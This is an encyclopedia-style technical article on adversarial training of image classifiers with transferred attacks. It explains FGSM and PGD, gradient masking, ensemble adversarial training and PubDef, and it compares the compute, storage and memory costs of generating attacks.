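# Adversarial training on transferred attacks, and why the cost of generating them matters

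## Adversarial examples, transfer and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to inputs manipulated to make it fail. During training, the developer generates such inputs and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Researchers have developed the method mostly on image classifiers. The standard version computes the attacks on the model being trained, while related defences take them from other models or from earlier versions of the same model. Computing time is a constant concern. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* that generating the attacks took up most of the training time.

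### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. For images the usual limit applies to each pixel separately. If $x$ is the original image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, the rule is

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Researchers write the budget as a fraction of the brightness range, such as 8/255 or 0.03, or as a number of brightness levels, such as 8.

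In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An image classifier called GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget $\epsilon$ stays the same for larger images, but $n$ grows, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its pushes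 largely cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks trained on random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, against 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial ones. Useful perturbations therefore have to be searched for, which takes computation.

### The min-max problem and two ways of attacking it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. For a training set of $N$ images it comes to this:

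$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for one image and its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the perturbation of that image and $\mathcal{S}$ for all perturbations within the budget. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of images, replaces the images with their attacked versions and then makes an ordinary weight update.

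Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so this update does not obviously improve the worst case. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

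Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the inner search. If the loss is small even at the true maximum, no perturbation within the budget fools the model. A weak search can stop short of that maximum, so a small loss where it stops is little evidence of robustness.

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

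The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in one step. This takes one pass, meaning one forward and backward computation through one model on one example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the designers of FGSM aimed for speed rather than the best possible attack.

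Projected gradient descent with $k$ steps (PGD-k) searches more carefully:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget around the original image back inside it. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. It needs a new gradient at every step, so it takes $k$ passes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8.

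A wide network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD-7. When the same network was trained on PGD-7 examples instead, its robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on attacked inputs, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy, on unmodified images, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% when trained without any defence.

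It is harder to say how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient methods would do little better, but it cannot rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods miss.

### Transfer

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they fool models other than the one the attacker computed them on. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model (many papers call it a surrogate), and the model under attack is the target model. Mądry and colleagues trained the same small, undefended network twice on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. PGD-7 attacks computed on one of the resulting networks cut that network's accuracy from 92.7% on clean images to 1.2%, and attacks computed on the other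 cut it to 6.6%.

Twins are probably the easiest case for an attacker. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested less similar pairs in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to compute attacks with a budget of 16/255 for 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. They then tested the attacked images on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and on ViT, a transformer. The table gives the share of attacked images that each model misclassified.

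| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same with variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

An attack with ten plain steps almost always succeeds on ResNet-50 but transfers worse than the single-step attack. Between the CIFAR-10 twins, the multi-step attack transferred better, with 6.6% accuracy under transferred PGD-7 and 32.9% under transferred FGSM. More passes therefore do not reliably make an attack transfer better, and the similarity between source and target seems to matter a good deal. Momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into each new step, improves transfer without extra passes. Variance tuning also uses gradients from points around the image, so each step requires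 more gradient computations.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) described geometrically why adversarial examples transfer between models. They estimated that these examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant part of which two models share. They also found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together. These findings don't explain why separately trained models end up so alike.

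Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer. Models that train on the same kind of data pick up the same fragile patterns, because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

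$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $\inf$ is the lowest value over the permitted perturbations $\Delta(x)$, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the two correlations. A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favors the shape of an ear over a faint pattern that no person would notice.

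In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new model trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations were almost the only thing connecting the images to their new labels, so they must have carried patterns that also hold for real images.

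A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a little of that accuracy may have come from robust features. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this concern. It used a fixed rule to assign the new class based on the old one, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

The evidence on transfer itself is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset of the stricter kind, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this dataset. The hypothesis predicts this, but it is only a correlation across five cases. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and from which no good classifier can learn. His result supports the link between transfer and shared features, but it also means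 that some adversarial examples have another origin, so a defence aimed at shared features could miss them. Robust and non-robust features may also be less separate than their definitions suggest, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they are entangled.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the target's parameters and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters, but can either send the target many queries and work from its outputs, or compute adversarial examples on source models and rely on transfer. The second method is called a black-box transfer attack.

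Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, argue that research has concentrated too heavily on the white-box case. A company can keep its weights secret, limit the rate of queries and watch for suspicious ones, but none of this stops someone from generating adversarial examples on a public model for the same task and using them against the company's model. Their attacker can use any such public model but cannot train a new one or query the target repeatedly. The most damaging combination of public model and attack algorithm reduced the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 80.4% to 0.0%. The best model with white-box adversarial training and the same architecture kept 36.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 63.0%. Few companies would accept a loss of 17 points on ordinary inputs, which is a large part of the case for defending against a weaker attacker. The argument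 does not apply to developers who publish their weights.

Adversarial training on white-box attacks also protects a network against transferred attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under white-box PGD-7, 64.2% accurate when the attacks came from an independently trained robust copy, and 86.0% accurate when they came from an undefended copy, barely below its clean accuracy. The same researchers note that a white-box PGD attacker can reliably find adversarial examples for a model trained only on attacks from similar networks.

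### Why train on transferred attacks

Despite that weakness, transferred attacks can remedy a flaw in how developers solve the min-max problem. The weights $\theta$ affect both the outer loss and the inner search. When a fast single-step attack approximates the inner maximum, training can reduce the loss either by making the model robust or by bending the loss surface around each image until the gradient no longer points toward the damaging perturbations. The second outcome is called gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.

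*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reported this on ImageNet. As expected, an undefended Inception v3 network made more errors under its own single-step attack (69.6%) than under one transferred from a related network, Inception v4 (43.8%). After single-step adversarial training, it made more errors under the transferred attack (36.3%) than under its own (26.6%). The trained network's examples were also less effective against other networks, fooling Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended version.

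Attacks from a separate model close off this route. Sitawarin and colleagues write the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y)\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $x_{\text{adv}}$ does not depend on $\theta$. No weight update can weaken an attack that someone else's gradients produced. The transferred example serves as an approximation to the inner maximum, and a poor one if source and target are as far apart as ResNet-50 and ViT. Running a longer PGD search on the model itself is the other remedy, at the price of $k$ passes for every example.

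Transferred attacks also resemble what a black-box attacker will use. An attacker without the target's weights has to compute perturbations on another model, so it makes sense to train on inputs produced the same way. This helps more when the defender's source models are similar to the attacker's.

Transferred attacks can come from fixed, pre-trained models, as in ensemble adversarial training and PubDef. Because these models' weights never change, a developer can compute their gradients in advance. Attacks can also come from other members of an ensemble, a group of sub-models whose outputs are averaged. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each sub-model on attacks against the others, and has to keep renewing those attacks because every sub-model keeps changing. The third source is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. ATTA (Zheng and colleagues) stores each perturbation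 from one round of training and carries it into the next, where it usually still works, then refines it on the current weights. Because this refinement ties the attack to the model in training again, ATTA's main advantage is that it needs fewer passes.

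## How to count what the attacks cost during training

Training times from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the network, the hardware and the length of the run. Counting passes removes most of these differences. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the running time of adversarial training as the number of passes per example, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of epochs (rounds through the training set). The choice of attack mainly changes the first number, so passes per example per epoch is a convenient measure for comparing attacks.

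### Passes per example

Ordinary training takes one pass, for the weight update, and PGD-$k$ adds $k$ more. An attack on $m$ source models at once needs a gradient from each model at every step, so it adds $mk$ passes. A developer who computes attacks on fixed source models before training can spread the computation over all $E$ epochs.

| Training method | Passes per example per epoch | With $k=10$, $m=4$, $E=50$ |
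|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $1$ | 1 |
| PGD-$k$ on the model in training | $1+k$ | 11 |
| $k$ steps on $m$ source models, repeated every epoch | $1+mk$ | 41 |
| $k$ steps on $m$ source models, computed once | $1+mk/E$ | 1.8 |

A developer who picks one source model at random for each batch needs only $1+k$ passes, however many models are in the pool. Training on the clean image as well as the attacked one adds one pass to each of the three adversarial methods.

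These formulas assume that every pass takes the same amount of compute, which is slightly wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead. A weight update takes about as much compute as three forward computations. An attack step takes only about as much as two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. The paper's training recipe uses the equivalent of 27 forward computations per example: 20 for ten PGD steps, one for the model's output on the clean image, and six for the update. The update takes twice the usual compute because the recipe uses TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. The total is nine times the compute of ordinary training, whereas the simple pass count gives eleven times.

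*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) still estimates training compute by multiplying the compute for one forward pass by 27 and then by the number of training images. For language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) likewise uses a separate, lower compute estimate for gradients taken only with respect to the input, and it spreads the compute for a one-time attack search over the training examples.

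### When it pays to compute the attacks once

Precomputed attacks on $m$ source models cost less than fresh PGD attacks on the trained model when

$$1+\frac{mk}{E} < 1+k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m<E$$

The number of attack steps and the lower compute per step both cancel out of the comparison. In a run of 50 epochs, a developer could attack 49 source models and still use less compute than by running PGD on the trained model.

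The condition is stricter if the attacks on source models take more steps than those on the trained model. FGSM on the trained model adds only one pass per epoch, so ten-step attacks on source models take less computation only if $10m<E$, which allows at most four source models over 50 epochs. If the attacks are equally long, storing $v$ attacked versions of each image changes the condition to $mv<E$. Source models larger than the trained model increase the computation in proportion to their size.

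Sitawarin and colleagues published a similar calculation for PubDef. They attacked four source models with ten PGD steps and stored four versions of each training image, each from a different random starting point. If $T$ is the time for one epoch of white-box adversarial training, generating the attacks takes about $16T$. Each epoch of training then takes $0.2T$, which roughly matches two passes (one clean image, one attacked) out of the eleven that PGD-10 needs. Over $N$ epochs the total is

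$$16T + 0.2NT$$

At 50 epochs this formula gives $26T$, compared with $50T$ for white-box adversarial training. The two totals are equal at 20 epochs. At 200 epochs, the length of PubDef's CIFAR-10 runs, they are $56T$ and $200T$.

The formula slightly understates the compute PubDef needs. It assumes that a pass through a source model takes as much compute as a pass through the trained model, but the public CIFAR-10 models that Sitawarin and colleagues considered include a WideResNet-70-16, which is several times larger than the WideResNet-34-10 they trained. The $0.2T$ also applies only when each update uses one randomly chosen attack. On ImageNet they trained on the attacks from all three source models at once, which takes four passes per update instead of two. The pass count for that run is about $29T$, still well below $50T$.

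Stored attacks save even more computation when a developer trains several models on them. Trying six combinations of training settings for 50 epochs each would take $16T+60T=76T$ by PubDef's formula, compared with $300T$ for white-box adversarial training. Storing one version of each image instead of four reduces generation to $4T$, and Sitawarin and colleagues lost only 0.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet by doing so.

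### What precomputed attacks give up

Image classifiers normally train on a newly cropped or flipped copy of each image at every epoch. This data augmentation makes it harder for the model to memorise the training set. But a stored perturbation lines up with only one of those copies. PubDef therefore augments each image twice, once before the attack and once after, so that the second crop moves the image and its perturbation together. On ImageNet, the second augmentation also needs a limit on resizing, because the first has already resized the image.

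ATTA has the same problem when it carries perturbations between epochs. Zheng and colleagues measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 41.6% without augmentation, 42.6% with augmentation that left the perturbations misaligned, and 51.0% when the perturbations were realigned with each new crop. ATTA refines its perturbations on the model being trained, so these results may not apply to fixed source models, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't switch augmentation off just to make storage easier.

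The other drawback of stored attacks is that they don't adapt as the trained model's weights change, whereas fresh PGD attacks target its current weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues found that white-box PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so PubDef's training, at $26T$, and white-box training, at $50T$, protect against different attackers. The break-even condition compares only their compute.

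### Storage and memory

FGSM changes each colour value by the full budget, so storing an attack takes only one bit per value, for the direction. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values, so its attack takes about 19 KB. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, this comes to about 24 GB per source model. Three source models with four versions each, as in PubDef's ImageNet run, would need about 290 GB, plus a few bytes per image to record the crop.

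PGD perturbations take more space to store because many pixels change by less than the full budget. With a budget of 4/255 and changes rounded to whole brightness levels, each value has nine possible changes, from −4 to +4. Storing these takes four bits per value, which raises the 24 GB to about 96 GB. Saving complete attacked images with one byte per value takes about 193 GB before compression. A developer could also keep only the signs of a PGD perturbation and push every pixel to the edge of the budget, but this produces a somewhat different attack that needs testing. These amounts fit on ordinary disks, although attacks from dozens of source models in several versions would reach terabytes.

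Memory on the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the training, is a separate and often tighter limit. An attack on several source models needs memory for their weights and intermediate results. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), attacks on 20 source models took five times as much time and memory as attacks on four. If the source models share an accelerator with the model being trained, they leave less memory for images, so the developer has to use smaller batches. Smaller batches may use the hardware less efficiently, and the pass count doesn't include that loss of efficiency.

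When an attack averages the losses of its source models, the developer can lower peak memory without adding passes by loading the models one at a time and adding up their gradients. The developer can also precompute the attacks, running the source models earlier or on other machines, so that only the model being trained has to be in memory during training.

Storing perturbations on the accelerator for reuse can take a lot of memory. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, peak memory was 4.6 GB for plain FGSM training and 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information accumulated earlier in training. One full-precision copy of the perturbations for 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 4.9 GB, so keeping such copies on the accelerator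 could explain much of the difference.

### Measured training times

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues measured how much training time went to generating attacks on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti. PGD-10 training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 2,027 minutes (nearly 34 hours), with 1,813 minutes spent generating attacks and 214 updating weights. The attacks therefore took 89% of the time, close to the 91% expected from counting ten attack passes and one update pass.

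Ordinary training took 55 minutes, and adversarial training took 37 times as long. Generating the attacks accounts for only part of this gap, because the weight updates alone took almost four times as long as the whole ordinary run. Zheng and colleagues trained both models until they converged, so the rest of the gap probably comes from a longer training schedule.

In the same measurements, weight updates took 214 of the run's 2027 minutes. Even if generating the attacks took no time, the run would be at most $2027/214\approx 9.5$ times faster. Any larger speed-up on this run, including the one reported for ATTA, must come partly from fewer or faster weight updates.

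Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps. They tested each model with PGD-20.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 min |
| PGD-3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 min |
| PGD-5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 min |
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 min |

Training time rises almost exactly in a straight line, by about 177 minutes per step, as the formula $1+k$ implies. Going from one step to three took 350 more minutes and added 19 points of robustness. The next two steps took about as long and added only 2 points, and the last five took another 887 minutes and added 3.5 points. The first few steps add by far the most robustness per minute here, although a developer who needs the most robust model may still want all ten.

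Developers often use fewer steps on large datasets. The ImageNet experiments in *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps instead of ten to save computation, which cuts the number of passes from eleven to four. Developers can also train on fewer examples, but this can reduce robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed a random 60% of CIFAR-10 early in single-step training, the time fell from 30 minutes to 16, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing defences, fell from 44.6% to 33.5%.

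Published ratios between adversarial and ordinary training vary widely. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a factor of up to thirty. Bartoldson and colleagues give a factor of nine, but it is per iteration and leaves out any difference in the number of iterations. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates that fine-tuning a pre-trained model on CIFAR-100 takes 19.6 hours with adversarial training and 7.3 hours without it, a factor of 2.7. These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing the number of attack steps and the length of both runs.

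Training times have also fallen a great deal since 2019. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, 100 epochs of PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 took 7,027 seconds, just under two hours, and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% in 2,647 seconds. These runs used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one in the 2019 experiments, so the improvement does not come from better methods alone.

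The most robust classifiers take far more computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% under AutoAttack in 2024, a record at the time, and needed more than $10^{21}$ FLOPs. It trained on 500 million examples, most of them images from generative models, while CIFAR-10's original training set has 50,000 images. At 27 forward computations per example, that is 13.5 billion forward computations. By the usual estimate, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama language model on a trillion words and word fragments took about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. Pan and Yao write in 2026 that leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images.

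The maximum possible speed-up is smaller for this recipe than for the 2019 run. If generating attacks took no compute, six of the 27 forward computations would remain, making training 4.5 times faster. That would be useful, but it would do little to bring human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images within reach. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching it with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly a billion times the compute of their record run.

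### Does efficiency matter more for defence than for attack?

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* claims that resource efficiency is "even more critical" when transferred attacks are used for adversarial training. This is probably true, because a defender has to attack a whole training set, possibly at every epoch, while an attacker computes each adversarial example once and may need only a few.

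In experiments by Yang and colleagues, SVRE, an elaborate attack on four source models, took 36.8 minutes for 1,000 images. At that speed, attacking ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once would take about 33 days, and repeating this for 50 epochs would take about four and a half years. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

How much a more efficient attack helps the defender depends on how often the attacks have to be recomputed. The table applies the pass formulas to ten-step attacks.

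| Training method | Passes per example per epoch | Speed-up if attacks cost half | Speed-up if attacks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the model in training | 11 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| Four source models, repeated every epoch | 41 | 2.0 times | 41 times |
| Four source models, computed once for 50 epochs | 1.8 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Four source models, computed once for 200 epochs | 1.2 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

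The claim is therefore right for defences that regenerate their attacks at every update, where almost any saving on the attack shortens training by nearly the same factor. DVERGE comes close to this because it has to keep renewing its attacks. The claim is much weaker for attacks that a developer computes once. PubDef uses four versions per image, so its attacks make up a larger share of the total than in the table, but even if generating them took no computation, the total would only fall from $26T$ to $10T$ at 50 epochs, and from $56T$ to $40T$ at 200.

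Even with fixed source models, a developer loses this advantage by generating a new attack for every random crop. The source models then have to run again at each epoch, which brings the computation back to $1+mk$ and makes the attack's efficiency important again.

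## Training on attacks made from fixed, pre-trained models

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues developed ensemble adversarial training to fix a flaw in single-step adversarial training. The method may also save compute, but that was a side benefit. It mixes attacks made from fixed models with attacks made from the model being trained. PubDef takes all its attacks from fixed models and defends against a narrower class of attacker.

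### How single-step training spoils the gradient

FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss around an image:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict the loss at every point within the budget, then moves to the point with the highest predicted loss. The prediction is accurate only if the loss changes at about the same rate all the way to the edge of the budget.

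Single-step adversarial training can end in gradient masking, where the loss surface curves so sharply near each training image that the attack's linear approximation of the loss becomes inaccurate. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate global minimum because it minimises the training loss without making the network robust.

They measured the damage with an approximation ratio:

$$r = \frac{L(\theta,\, x_{\text{single}},\, y)}{L(\theta,\, x_{\text{strong}},\, y)}$$

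The ratio is the loss after a single-step attack divided by the loss after a strong iterative attack, which stands in for the true maximum. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, the ratio was 19% without defenses and 7% after single-step adversarial training, so the network had trained on attacks that reached only a small part of the loss a stronger attack could reach. On MNIST, the ratio fell from 17% to 0% for one small convolutional network and from 25% to 0% for another.

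The error rates fit this explanation. The most damaging transferred attack raised the trained network's error to 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for an attack made from the network itself.

A small change to the attack gives more direct evidence. Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step, which moved each pixel up or down, and the other half on a normal gradient step from the new point. This still takes only one gradient computation. The trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, above the 58.3% from two gradient steps, so following the gradient at the original image worked worse than moving at random. On the undefended network, two gradient steps caused more errors than the random start, as expected (86.3% against 80.0%).

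They also searched around each of 500 images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were each roughly aligned with the gradient and caused an error. The undefended network had more than 50 for around 30% of the images. At budgets of 10/256 and above, the trained network had none for about 80% of the images but at least 90 for most of the others. This search also starts from the gradient, so it may find nothing only because the gradient is misleading.

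When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the random-start attack, it classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The method needs a few pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed. Training then repeats three steps for every batch of images:

1. Choose a source model at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
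2. Compute a single-step attack on that source for half of the images, and replace those images with their attacked versions.
3. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, with the correct labels.

Over many epochs, each image therefore appears with perturbations from several sources. Step 2 uses Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves the image toward the class to which the source model assigns the lowest probability.

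Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks this way on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The first was an Inception v3, with another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet as its fixed sources. The second was also an Inception v3, and added an Inception ResNet v2 to those sources. The third was an Inception ResNet v2, with an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2 as its sources.

For testing, they used three networks not used in training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. They ran five attack methods on each network and on all three together, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The last column of the table gives the error under whichever attack raised it most.

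| Network and training | Clean error | Error under its own Step-LL attack | Worst error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
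| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with single-step training, training on attacks from fixed, pre-trained models lowered the worst error on transferred attacks by about seven points on both architectures. Error on clean inputs rose by around two points on Inception v3 and by 0.4 points on Inception ResNet v2.

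Error under the network's own attack rose, reaching 43.3% with three fixed sources. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of training attacks made on the network itself, which was a quarter with three sources and a third with two. Part of the rise may also be a sign of recovery, because a single-step attack works better when the gradient is meaningful. The approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed sources and to 18% with three, close to the undefended network's 19%. Two gradient steps also went back to doing more damage than the random start.

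The networks remained vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks, with error rates under iterative attacks and the random-start attack about as high as after single-step training. In 2017 this seemed a limited problem for a defence against black-box attackers, because the iterative attacks of the time transferred poorly and plain FGSM caused the most errors in these tests. Later attacks transferred much better and reduced these networks' accuracy.

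A competition at the NIPS 2017 conference tested the defence against other participants' attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack, while the runner-up had 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network's accuracy without an attack was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final submissions built on it. The final winner used a denoising method and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The submission with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, made random changes to each image before passing it to the released network. Average accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how these defences would do against an attacker who picks the best method.

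### Decoupling or diversity

Ensemble adversarial training makes most of the attacks independent of the weights being trained, which Tramèr and colleagues call decoupling, and draws the attacks from a more diverse set of models. They credit decoupling with most of the benefit. Going from two fixed source models to three lowered the worst-case error on transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, and clean error rose by the same amount.

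Their MNIST experiments separate the two effects better, because some networks trained with attacks from a single fixed model that shared their architecture. This decouples many of the attacks from the network being trained while adding almost no diversity. The table gives the worst error under 12 transferred attacks.

| MNIST network | Single-step training | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
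|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B (convolutional, with input dropout) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C (convolutional) | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D (fully connected) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Networks A and C, whose approximation ratios had fallen to 0%, got most of their improvement from one fixed source. For network D, one fixed source made the worst case worse and three made it slightly better. Its average error likewise rose from 23.5% to 28.0% with one source and fell to 15.6% with three. D had kept a ratio of 16% after single-step training, so there was less masking to repair. These results support the emphasis on decoupling where masking is severe, but four small networks aren't enough to show how much diversity matters elsewhere.

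In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for diversity with a newer defence. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network in front of it to estimate the perturbation in an incoming image and subtract it. They compute the training attacks on frozen classifiers, so the network being trained can't weaken them, even when there is only one source. Any further gain from adding sources must therefore come from something other than decoupling the attacks from that network.

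Their full method draws on ten pre-trained convolutional networks and changes the source after every batch. If network $i$ supplied the last attacks, it chooses network $j$ next with a probability proportional to

$$\ln(1+W_{ij})\left(1-\frac{M_j}{\sum_l M_l}\right)$$

$W_{ij}$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two networks' output scores, which measures how far one set of scores has to shift to match the other. $M_j$ is the number of times the method has already chosen network $j$. The formula favours a source that differs from the last one, and the second factor keeps the same few networks from supplying most of the attacks.

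The table shows the average accuracy of a protected ResNet-34 under four attacks made from ShuffleNet-V2, a network outside the training pool. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, used here with small images.

| Source of the training attacks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected classifier only | 91.9% | 67.9% | 64.4% |
| Pre-trained networks chosen at random | 93.2% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
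| Pre-trained networks chosen by the formula | 94.8% | 71.9% | 69.9% |

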